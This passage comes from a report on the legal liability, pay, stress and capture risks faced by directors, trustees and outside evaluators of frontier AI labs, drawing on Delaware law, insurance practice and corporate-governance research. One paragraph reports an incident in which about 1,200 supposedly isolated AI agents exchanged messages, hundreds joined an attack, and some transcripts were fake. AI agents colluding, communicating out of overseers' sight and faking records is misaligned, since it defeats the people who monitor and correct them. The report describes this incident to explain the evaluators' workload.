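If a suit goes ahead, the company can often cover the director's costs, which is called indemnification. Under the Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), what the company may pay depends on who is suing. When a customer or regulator sues, the company may pay legal fees, damages, fines and settlements, as long as the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct did not harm the company. Many suits against directors are instead derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. In these suits, the company may pay the director's legal fees but not the damages, since it would be paying itself.

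A dissenter might worry about who approves the payment. For a sitting director, the directors who are not part of the lawsuit usually decide, though independent lawyers or the stockholders can decide instead. A director who wins the case is entitled to legal fees even if the other directors object.

Directors' and officers' insurance fills most of the remaining gap. Delaware lets a company insure its directors even against losses it could not indemnify, including derivative settlements. Side A coverage pays directors when the company can't. A company can also buy a separate Side A policy for its outside directors, so managers' legal bills don't use up the coverage.

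### The duty to monitor

Directors can also breach their duty of loyalty by doing nothing. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid large penalties over illegal payments to doctors. In a 1996 case about the company, the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that news of serious problems reaches the board. A plaintiff can prove a breach by showing that the board had no reporting system at all, or that it had one and knowingly ignored the warnings. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that this duty is part of the duty of loyalty, so exculpation does not apply.

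Such a claim requires more than incompetence: directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs", according to a passage quoted in Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019). Judges have called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a plaintiff could at least get past a motion to dismiss. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) reports that three people died and that recalling all its products nearly bankrupted the company. Food safety was Blue Bell's most important risk, but according to JD Supra, its board had no food-safety committee, received no regular reports on the subject from management and had no schedule for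 discussing it. The company had nominally complied with federal food-safety rules, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board was monitoring food safety.

The Boeing case followed the same reasoning. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery let the main claims against the directors proceed. Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) reports that this was the largest sum ever for an oversight claim in Delaware and that insurance covered all of it. Boeing also agreed to create a way for employees to raise concerns and to add a director with aviation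 or safety experience, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*.

In August 2026 the same court dismissed new oversight claims against Boeing's directors. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith is still hard to plead, even after events that make headlines.

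Resigning does not always protect a director from being sued. In 2013, a judge refused to dismiss claims against independent directors of the coal company Puda, who had resigned after discovering that its chairman had taken its assets. The judge doubted that they could simply leave the chairman in control of the company. The ruling was one of the decisions that year that made directors worry about quitting in protest.

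### What a claim over an AI catastrophe would need

Suppose criminals used a lab's model to help disable a hospital network, and the lab then paid heavy fines and lost customers. Shareholders could sue the directors over the lab's losses. The patients could not bring an oversight claim, because directors owe the duty to monitor to the company and its shareholders.

The shareholders would probably first demand the board's records. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) says such a demand gave Boeing's shareholders the facts they needed. Since 2025, Delaware has largely limited these demands to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so a director's objection is much more useful as a defence if it appears in the minutes.

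Shareholders would struggle to argue that a leading lab had no reporting system, since Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. They would have a better chance if they could show that directors knew about a specific danger and ignored it. An embedded evaluator could supply the evidence. If METR had warned the board in writing about the flaw that the criminals later used, directors who never followed up would be vulnerable to a suit. A director who had demanded a fix and been outvoted would have a good defence. Some boards might prefer not to receive such warnings in writing, but a board that avoided hearing about its main risk would start to resemble Blue Bell's.

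The claim would also be stronger if the lab had broken a law. After hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers, shareholders sued its directors and lost. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company violated the law. It argues that California's SB 53 makes AI safety partly a matter of legal compliance. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. On this analysis, it would be a governance problem if the board never heard about SB 53, but directors would be acting in bad faith only if they heard about it and ignored it.

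That reading is plausible, but nobody had brought an oversight claim over AI when Stanford published the analysis in 2026. No court has decided whether a model's safety matters to a lab the way food safety mattered to Blue Bell.

### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' returns, and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe those people no duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue the board for balancing these interests badly.

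Shareholders can make that claim, but they are unlikely to win. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by balancing competing interests badly.

This makes it safer for a director to vote to delay a profitable release, because the public benefit is a legitimate reason to give up revenue. But the same rule also protects a director who votes to release. OpenAI's directors have less discretion, because Delaware's attorney general required them to consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security.

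The rules on who may sue also differ between the two labs. At an unlisted company such as OpenAI, shareholders need 2% of the shares to challenge how directors balance competing interests. At a listed company such as Anthropic, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a company worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion, so many more investors can bring this claim against Anthropic's directors than against OpenAI's. Neither threshold applies to an ordinary claim that directors failed to monitor.

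### How often directors pay

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), law professors Black, Cheffins and Klausner looked for every case since 1980 in which outside directors of listed US companies had personally paid damages or legal fees. Settlements often conceal who paid, so they interviewed senior lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases in about 25 years, ten of which involved failures of oversight. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone. Even if all 13 cases had come from those suits, outside directors would have paid in only 0.4% of them.

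These are some of the oversight cases:

| Company | What outside directors paid | Why they were not fully protected |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | $24.75 million, from 12 directors | Bankrupt, and insurers contested coverage |
| Enron | $13 million from ten directors, plus $1.5 million in a pension case | Bankrupt, with losses far above its insurance |
| Trans Union (*Van Gorkom*) | $135,000 each, given to charity | Damages exceeded its $10 million policy |
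| Ramtek | $300,000 from two audit committee members, plus legal fees | Insolvent, with no insurance |
| Unnamed company, early 2000s | A mid-six-figure sum each, from several directors | Insolvent, and the insurer alleged fraud in the application |

The WorldCom and Enron directors paid because the investors leading the lawsuits insisted on it. New York State's pension fund, which led the WorldCom case, wanted to warn other boards. WorldCom's directors paid an average of about $2 million each, though there was no evidence that they knowingly took part in the fraud.

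Black and colleagues argue that investors can rarely force directors to pay with their own money. A solvent company can usually indemnify its directors, and investors who insist on personal payments may have to accept a smaller settlement. The risk becomes serious in what they call a "perfect storm," when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, investors have a strong claim under federal securities law, and the directors or managers most at fault are wealthy.

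Anthropic's directors are now exposed to claims under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes directors liable for false statements in the document a company files when it sells shares to the public, unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check them. Exculpation does not protect them, because section 11 is federal law. If Anthropic's prospectus had misdescribed its safety practices, investors could sue the outside directors without having to prove bad faith. But directors who discover a problem before the offering can avoid liability by resigning and telling the Securities and Exchange Commission in writing that they won't be responsible for the statement.

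The Boeing settlement suggests that insurance still protects directors of solvent companies, even after hundreds of deaths. Outside directors rarely pay in other countries either, according to *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a shorter article based on the same research.

For most candidates deciding whether to accept, the expected legal loss is therefore small. A 0.4% chance of paying WorldCom's average of $2 million comes to about $8,000 per lawsuit, compared with the earlier estimate of $450,000 in fees lost with board seats after a serious failure. But these figures describe past lawsuits, mostly at companies that survived, and a catastrophe at an AI lab could be much worse.

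### What insurance may not cover

Bankruptcy is the greatest danger, because a company without money cannot indemnify anyone. After the insurance company Baldwin-United went bankrupt, a court let it advance legal fees to its current directors but not to former ones, so a director who had resigned in protest could have been worse off than one who stayed.

Directors may then need insurance even to defend themselves against a weak claim. If the policy is too small, they may have to settle because they cannot pay for a trial, a situation that Black and colleagues call "can't afford to win". The defendants may all share one policy, so a lab's managers could use up the money on their own legal fees before an outside director's case reached court.

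Insurers can also refuse to pay. They may try to cancel a policy because the company lied when it applied, as several insurers did after accounting frauds. An insurer could do the same to a lab that hid serious safety incidents from it. A severability clause protects directors who did not know about the lie. Policies also commonly exclude lawsuits between people insured under the same policy, which could matter if one director sued the others.

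Most directors' policies exclude claims for bodily injury, so they might not cover a lawsuit by victims' families. The exclusion did not prevent payment in the Boeing case, where the plaintiffs were shareholders. Some insurers have also begun to write exclusions for AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted one for directors' policies that would end coverage for nearly all AI-related claims, which would make a policy almost worthless to an AI lab's director.

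Finally, the losses may exceed any insurance policy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. AI labs have no such cap. A lab's directors are not automatically liable for what the lab owes, but a large enough claim could bankrupt the lab and leave the directors with only their insurance.

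### Trustees and nonprofit directors

Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so their duties come mainly from the trust agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company and large enough groups of long-term stockholders could go to court to enforce the agreement. The company could therefore sue the trustees who oversee it.

Delaware law allows a trust agreement to excuse trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct. It also allows, but does not require, a company to indemnify and insure people who serve a trust at the company's request. The trustees' protection therefore depends on the terms of their agreements.

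A court might also treat the trust as a controlling stockholder because it can elect most of the board, which would give it further duties. Since 2025, Delaware law has exempted controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness. A trustee who does nothing is still probably safer than one who replaces directors against management's wishes, because a replacement gives opponents a specific decision to challenge.

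The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue its directors for neglecting its charitable mission. This suits a safety overseer better than shareholder suits would, since the attorneys general are supposed to protect the mission and not investors' returns. Directors who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company have to answer to both the attorneys general and the company's shareholders. A 1997 federal law shields nonprofit volunteers from many negligence claims, but it doesn't protect people who receive significant pay.

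A threat of liability can pressure a director even if nobody sues. In 2023, for example, a company lawyer told Helen Toner that she would breach her duties by staying on OpenAI's board.

### Evaluators

Neither the business judgment rule nor exculpation protects an outside evaluator. A lab may agree to indemnify an evaluator but does not have to, so most of an evaluator's legal protection comes from its contract with the lab.

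That contract also creates the most immediate risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes possible terms such as non-disclosure agreements, limits on taking copies out of the building and rules for storing or deleting notes. If an evaluator published a passage that the lab had redacted, the lab could sue for breach of contract, and also for misuse of a trade secret if the passage revealed a training method. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. It does not cover publication, or a report that a model is dangerous when no lawbreaking is suspected.

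An evaluator risks being sued for defamation if its report accuses a person or company of something that turns out to be false. Truth is a defence, but the evaluator may need the lab's confidential records to prove it. OpenAI limits what Apollo may report from interviews with employees, which gives Apollo some protection.

Evaluators could also face claims for professional negligence if they missed a danger that a competent tester would have found. The lab could sue for poor work, unless the contract limited its claims. Investors would have a harder time, because American courts have long restricted negligence claims by people who were not an auditor's clients but lost money relying on its report. Courts are generally more open to negligence claims over physical injuries.

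It is unclear what a competent evaluation must include. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could use voluntary AI standards as evidence of reasonable practice. But an evaluator could run the same tests as everyone else and still be negligent. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owners careless because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. The standard for evaluations may become clearer under Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

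For now, evaluators have more reason to fear being sued over what they publish than over a danger they miss. They can usually avoid a dispute by leaving out a sentence, and nobody may ever discover a danger they missed. Charnock and colleagues warn that legal risk, real or imagined, could lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. The risk is especially serious for a small nonprofit that could not afford a long lawsuit against a lab.

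### Does liability keep good people away?

According to Black and colleagues, fear of liability has long been one of the main reasons candidates turn down board seats, even though directors almost never pay. India has provided two tests of whether this fear changes what people do.

In January 2009 the chairman of Satyam, a large Indian software company, admitted to years of false accounts, which gave independent directors across the country reason to think they might be personally liable. *Deterrence for Independent Directors and Corporate Boards* (Chakrabarti and Subramanian, 2012) found that independent directors then left in large numbers, reducing both their share and their quality on Indian boards.

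The government then clarified that independent directors were not liable under the existing law, but a new one made them liable from April 2014 if they knew about and consented to a company's wrongdoing or had not acted diligently. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, studied listed companies before and after the change:

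| Year to March | Independent directors who left |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 10.2% |
| 2015, the first year of liability | 13.9% |
| 2016 | 8.6% |

Resignations caused the increase, and most of the departures came in the first six months. Executive directors, whose liability did not change, were not significantly more likely to leave. Directors who gave up all their independent seats were also less likely to take another the next year.

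Departures rose most at companies that had broken stock exchange rules, were in industries with a reputation for corruption, were hard to monitor or paid directors little. Academics and people with degrees in accounting, finance or law were less likely than others to leave before the reform, but became more likely to after it. Some poor directors left too, particularly those who often missed meetings, and attendance improved among directors who stayed. Overall, Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimate that replacing the departing directors reduced the value of the companies by 1.16%.

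India introduced other rules for boards at about the same time, including a requirement to have at least one woman. The researchers found that these rules did not explain the departures, though they could not rule out every other cause. The effect would probably be smaller at an American AI lab, because the Indian law barred companies from indemnifying independent directors for wrongdoing and few Indian companies had bought insurance for them. Labs should still worry that academics and experts left, because those are the people they most need.

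China had a similar shock in November 2021, when a Guangzhou court ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical and others to pay investors 2.46 billion yuan over the company's false accounts. The court held five independent directors jointly liable for up to 5% or 10% of that sum. Ten per cent was about $38 million, and the job paid roughly 100,000 yuan ($16,000) a year. Dozens of independent directors at other companies resigned within weeks. Some may have planned to leave anyway, but resignations had also risen after China increased penalties for directors in 2020. In January 2022 the Supreme People's Court set out defences for independent directors, including having formally objected to a false statement and not voted for it.

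### How much liability should overseers face?

Black and colleagues defend the near-absence of personal payments in a companion article, *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis*. They argue that directors already risk their time and reputation, and that too much fear of lawsuits could put off good candidates and make those who serve excessively cautious. At an AI lab, that fear might produce caution some people would welcome, but it might also lead directors to demand more legal paperwork or leave at the first sign of trouble, neither of which makes a model safer.

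Nevada's experience suggests that some liability is useful. The state reduced the liability of directors and managers in 2001. According to a summary by Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust found that Nevada companies then lost value and had to correct their accounts more often. Donelson and Yust could not separate the effect on directors from the effect on managers, who have much more control over the accounts.

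Liability for bad faith seems worth keeping at AI labs. It exposes directors who knowingly ignore a danger to lawsuits, but should not worry an honest candidate much. Liability for ordinary mistakes would be more likely to drive away academics and experts. Neither kind does much about dangers that mainly hurt outsiders, because shareholders have little reason to sue unless the company loses money.

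American law already comes close to this balance while a lab is solvent. If the lab goes bankrupt, a director who objected to the fatal decision may have to pay for a lawyer just like the directors who approved it.

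## What does the job pay, and what does it cost in time and strain?

Outside directors almost never pay damages, so most candidates have more reason to ask about pay and hours than about liability. Directors earn a lot per hour. Evaluators work full time, and many could earn several times as much at the labs they check.

### What directors and trustees receive

Outside directors of S&P 500 companies earned about $327,000 on average in 2024, more than half of it in shares, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors suggest the work takes around 250 hours a year, which makes the rate about $1,300 an hour. Few professors or former officials can earn that much elsewhere, though the chief executive of a drug company can.

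*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's S-1, including a document on director pay. Its terms may be more or less generous than average, but any normal fee would be tiny compared with what the managers own. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each draw a salary of $1.4 million, and that each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth $21 billion to $30 billion if the market values the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, a 1% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $210 million, more than the average outside director would earn in 600 years. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding.

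Anthropic's trustees are expected to have no financial stake in the company's value, but this doesn't rule out a fixed fee. A fee would probably matter little to Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former central banker who can earn a great deal elsewhere. It could matter much more to a younger academic or a nonprofit researcher, so it would affect who can afford to serve.

OpenAI is not a listed company, so it does not have to publish what its directors earn. But the OpenAI Foundation is a charity and must list its directors' pay in an annual tax return.

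### What evaluators give up

In 2025 METR advertised research jobs at roughly $250,000 to $450,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offered up to about £145,000 ($190,000). Anthropic advertised some research jobs that year at up to about $560,000.

Shares widen the gap much further. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Shares can also rise quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and, as Kahn reports, at $965 billion the following May. Ignoring newly issued shares, someone who turned down an Anthropic stock grant that September to work for an evaluator missed a fivefold gain in eight months.

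Someone deciding whether to accept an evaluator's job has to consider the income they would give up by not working at a lab. Suppose an evaluator earns $350,000 a year and could get $400,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares at a lab. The evaluator's job then has to offer other benefits, such as influence, freedom to publish or a clear conscience, that are worth more than $1.5 million a year to them. Some people value those things that highly. Others may not want to help build frontier models however much it paid, or may not have an offer from a lab.

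The pay gap probably selects for people who care about the work, who are also the most likely to object when they find something wrong. But the gap also shrinks the pool of candidates and is harder on people with children or debts. A standing job offer from a lab may not protect an evaluator from the consequences of dismissal, because it comes from the kind of company the evaluator may have to criticize.

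### Cash, shares or nothing

A large cash fee attracts candidates but can discourage dissent, and it may be a sign that the board is too comfortable. Ivan Brick, Oded Palmon and John Wald found in 2006 that American companies that paid their directors unusually well tended to overpay their chief executives too, and that this excess pay was followed by weaker performance. They suspected cronyism, although companies that are hard to run might need to pay everyone more.

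Shares have a more complicated effect, because they give an overseer a reason to prevent any disaster that would hurt the share price. Suppose a director owns $1 million of a lab's shares. Delaying a release would cut the price by 10%, costing the director $100,000. Going ahead might lead to an accident that halves the price, costing $500,000. A director who considered only money would prefer the delay only if the chance of an accident were above 20%. The public might want a delay even if the chance were 1%, since most of the people an accident could harm own no shares.

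Research on ordinary companies fits this reasoning. Sanjai Bhagat, Dennis Carey and Charles Elson found in 1999 that poorly performing companies were more likely to replace their chief executive when outside directors owned more stock. Those directors were protecting their own money, and in that situation good oversight also served shareholders' interests. Stock options can instead weaken oversight, because their holders gain when the share price rises but lose less when it falls. Deborah Archambeault, Todd DeZoort and Dana Hermanson found in 2008 that companies that gave their audit committees more options were more likely to restate their accounts later.

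An outside director's financial incentives are usually modest. David Yermack estimated in 2004 that a director of a Fortune 500 company earned about 11 cents for every $1,000 of value the company gained, counting pay, the risk of losing the seat and the chance of gaining others. Small payments can still change simple behaviour. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira found that directors attended meetings more reliably when companies paid higher attendance fees, even though a typical fee was only about $1,000.

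Cash and shares both have drawbacks as pay for a safety overseer. A cash fee discourages dissent, as do shares that a director forfeits on leaving. Shares also discourage a director from delaying a profitable release, so cash seems the better choice for someone whose main job is to protect the public.

Unpaid overseers have no fee to lose, which should make dissent easier. But only people with wealth, a generous employer or a strong sense of mission can give up 250 hours a year, and they may put their paid work first when the two conflict. A person's financial stake is also a poor predictor of their vote. Of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, three had no equity and one, Ilya Sutskever, had a fortune in shares.

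### Rewards other than money

Bernanke said he was "honored" to join Anthropic's trust and hoped to contribute to its mission, according to Anthropic. Kahn quotes a statement in which Christopher Stubbs said that he uses AI tools in his research every day and, as a grandfather, wanted to help make sure AI benefits humanity in the long run. These reasons are believable, even though people rarely mention money or status when they accept a public role, because Bernanke already had a Nobel Prize, and Stubbs had shared a Breakthrough Prize and served as Harvard's dean of science. A new title adds less prestige for someone who is already famous, so such people may need to believe that they will have real influence.

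Curiosity is another motive. Trustees and directors learn early what frontier models can do, which is useful to almost anyone in public life. It may be especially useful to Vas Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, because Anthropic considers healthcare one of the areas where AI could do the most good. Evaluators study models and internal data that other researchers cannot see. For a scientist, that access may be the best part of the job, and losing it may be the most painful part of a dispute with a lab.

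### Do directors work harder at famous companies?

Prestige also affects how hard directors work. Ronald Masulis and Shawn Mobbs tested this on directors who sat on the boards of several listed American companies between 1997 and 2012. They assumed that bigger companies give their directors more prestige, and measured size by market value. They counted a seat as high-ranking if its company was at least 10% larger than the smallest company the director served.

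In a 2014 paper, they found that this ranking affected how often directors attended meetings, whether they joined time-consuming committees and whether they stayed when the company was doing badly. In a 2017 paper, they examined whether the extra effort prevents trouble. When one more independent director came to see a seat as high-ranking, the company's chance of breaking the terms of its loans fell by 1.43 percentage points, and its chance of backdating an option grant to its chief executive fell by 0.57 points. Delistings, shareholder lawsuits and dividend cuts also became less likely.

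Masulis and Mobbs considered two other explanations, that large companies get into less trouble and that careful directors avoid companies that look risky. They compared companies of similar size, and also looked at cases in which a seat fell in a director's ranking only because another of the director's companies had grown. Nothing had changed at the lower-ranked company, yet its risk of trouble went up. This is fairly strong evidence that directors shift their attention towards their most prestigious seats.

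A lab worth a trillion dollars would rank first among almost any director's board seats. Going by this research, its outside directors would probably attend the meetings, read the papers and take on committee work, while giving less attention to their other boards. They would also risk more damage to their reputations, because Masulis and Mobbs found that failures at directors' more visible companies hurt them more in the labour market.

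But the effort they measured went into protecting shareholders. The same directors also oversaw more share buybacks and dividend increases, which investors like but have nothing to do with safety. A director of a famous lab might work hard to prevent an accounting scandal and still give too little attention to a danger that would mainly hurt other people.

Prestige may also discourage dissent. Directors who are reluctant to leave a prestigious board in bad times could work to fix problems or keep quiet to keep their seats. The study cannot distinguish these motives.

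The ranking is also hard to apply to overseers who are not professional directors, because the researchers counted board seats but not a director's main job. Narasimhan may well give Novartis priority over Anthropic however famous the lab becomes. A physicist such as Stubbs may care more about other physicists' opinions than about the size of the company he oversees.

### How a crisis changes the workload

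The work averages five hours a week, but it can be spread unevenly. Nikos Vafeas studied 307 American companies from 1990 to 1994 and found that their boards met more often after the share price fell. Operating performance tended to improve after years with unusually many meetings, so the extra work may have benefited the companies.

A director's fee does not usually rise during a crisis. A crisis that takes 20 hours a week for three months adds about 250 hours and halves the average director's hourly pay to around $650. The timing is a bigger problem for people with demanding jobs, because they cannot postpone a crisis until a quieter month. Adam D'Angelo was running Quora when he spent the weekend after Altman's dismissal negotiating over OpenAI's future.

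Evaluators also have to respond to crises. In the summer of 2026, METR staff spent six days at OpenAI, without pay, investigating an attack by the company's own AI agents, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators could not assume the records were genuine, because 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. METR published its findings on August 26, two weeks after it had begun assessing research at Anthropic. Few organizations can do this kind of work, so crises at several labs in the same month would strain the same small group of people.

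### Stress and secrecy

There is very little direct evidence on how board service affects outside directors' health, and even less on people who oversee AI labs, but research on chief executives gives some reason for concern. In *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* (2021), Mark Borgschulte, Marius Guenzel, Canyao Liu and Ulrike Malmendier used machine learning to estimate how old chief executives looked in photographs. Those whose industries had suffered badly in the Great Recession came to look about a year older than the others. In a longer set of records, a severe industry downturn shortened a chief executive's life by an estimated 1.1 years, while laws that protected companies from takeovers lengthened it by about two.

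Those results do not apply to outside directors, who spend a few hours a week on the company and have usually built their careers elsewhere. Full-time evaluators spend much more time at a lab but do not have to run it.

Research on job strain may be closer to the evaluators' situation. Psychologists use the term for work that combines heavy demands with little control. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined data on nearly 200,000 European workers and found that people with job strain were 23% more likely to develop heart disease. An evaluator who believes a model is dangerous but has no power to stop its release might fit the description. But evaluators also choose much of their own work, and nobody has measured their job strain.

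Confidentiality makes a worrying discovery harder to live with. A director who is worried about a planned release cannot describe it to a spouse or a friend, and may not be able to discuss it even with colleagues. METR (2026) limits which of its own staff can see its most sensitive information, including labs' training methods, release dates and internal incidents. These limits are sensible, since a leak could help attackers and would destroy the labs' trust, but they could leave an evaluator with only a handful of people to ask whether a fear is reasonable.

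Michael Slepian and colleagues found in 2017 that people thought about their secrets in private far more often than they had to hide them in conversation, and that the private thinking, rather than the hiding, was associated with lower well-being. They studied personal secrets such as infidelity, which often involve shame. An overseer's secrets are different, but overseers may have a similar habit of going over them alone.

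Isolation could also affect whether an overseer dissents. People usually test an alarming idea on someone they trust before they act on it. An overseer who can't do that may decide the lab's experts must know better, or may grow more certain of a mistaken fear.

### Lawyers and hackers

Critics of a lab can also come under pressure at home. In 2025 OpenAI, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, while he was having dinner with his wife. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for the group's communications with journalists and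 congressional offices about its restructuring. He said insurers afterwards refused to cover the group.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding the critics and whether they were working with Musk. A company in a lawsuit is entitled to look for evidence of that. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and saw the demand as an attempt to intimidate critics. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes time and money for legal advice, and a small group has little of either.

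None of these people had an official role in overseeing OpenAI, but an official role would not have protected them from a subpoena. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had to testify about Altman's dismissal years after they had left the board. Toner also faced a wave of online abuse at the time of the dismissal. Anyone who joins a lab's board risks having strangers one day read their messages about the lab.

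METR has also had to deal with hackers. In March 2026 an attacker found a website that a METR researcher had built with AI, took a key that gave access to public AI models, and used it for three weeks. METR values the stolen usage at about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR cut off all of the researcher's access and wiped their laptop, so the theft must have been miserable for the researcher as well as expensive for the developer.

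A larger attack began in early May. Hackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff messages to trick them into giving up access. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive information in either case.

The May attackers seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, rather than revenge for anything METR had published. This means that evaluators become targets simply because of what labs let them see. METR has since hired a head of security and plans to hire more security staff. A professor who serves as a trustee would have to rely on a university's defences or ask the lab for help. Accepting the lab's help could mean letting it manage the devices on which the trustee discusses whether to oppose it.

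## How do overseers come to depend on the lab they check?

A trustee may depend on a lab for something small, such as managing their phone, but overseers can also depend on it for their appointment, income, friendships, next job and information. Any of these can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. Capture doesn't require a bribe or bad intentions, and an honest overseer may not notice it happening.

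### Being chosen

Directors may go easy on a chief executive who helped to choose them. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen tested this in 2014 by measuring what share of each American company's board had joined after the chief executive took office. The larger the share, the less closely the chief executive's job security depended on performance. The chief executive's pay was also higher, but not more closely tied to results. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office was a better predictor of a board's strictness than the total number of independent directors.

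The researchers found this pattern even after accounting for chief executives' time in office. Time in office could produce part of it, because successful chief executives stay longer and so see more of their directors replaced. The pattern also fits the Chinese voting records, in which directors dissented more after the chair who appointed them left.

The measure is less useful at a young company. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it began, so all its outside directors joined after him, but the trust chose most of them. Of the OpenAI Foundation's directors at the time of the 2025 restructuring, only Adam D'Angelo had joined before Sam Altman became chief executive.

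Labs choose their evaluators directly. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he gave METR as his example. A lab can pick an evaluator it expects to find reasonable, so the choice can favour the lab even if the evaluator never changes its views. For this reason, Gyges thinks that METR was never independent and that "capture" is therefore the wrong word for it.

### Being paid

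Credit rating agencies provide a natural test of how payment affects ratings, because they changed who paid them. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and raised them to the same level once the bond issuers paid. It raised ratings only on bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most to gain.

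An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is stronger evidence, because the researchers could check whether the auditors' reports were true. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions several times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system on 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

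The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

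Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors made them up. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed.

Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported much more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment a general rule.

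The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because three of the four began together. Central payment alone might achieve little, since an auditor who is paid regardless can skip visiting the factory. The repeat measurements were probably essential, but they are hard to copy at an AI lab. A second evaluator can rerun a test on a model, just as an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but much of what METR publishes is judgement about incomplete evidence, on which honest experts could differ.

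### What METR and Accenture receive

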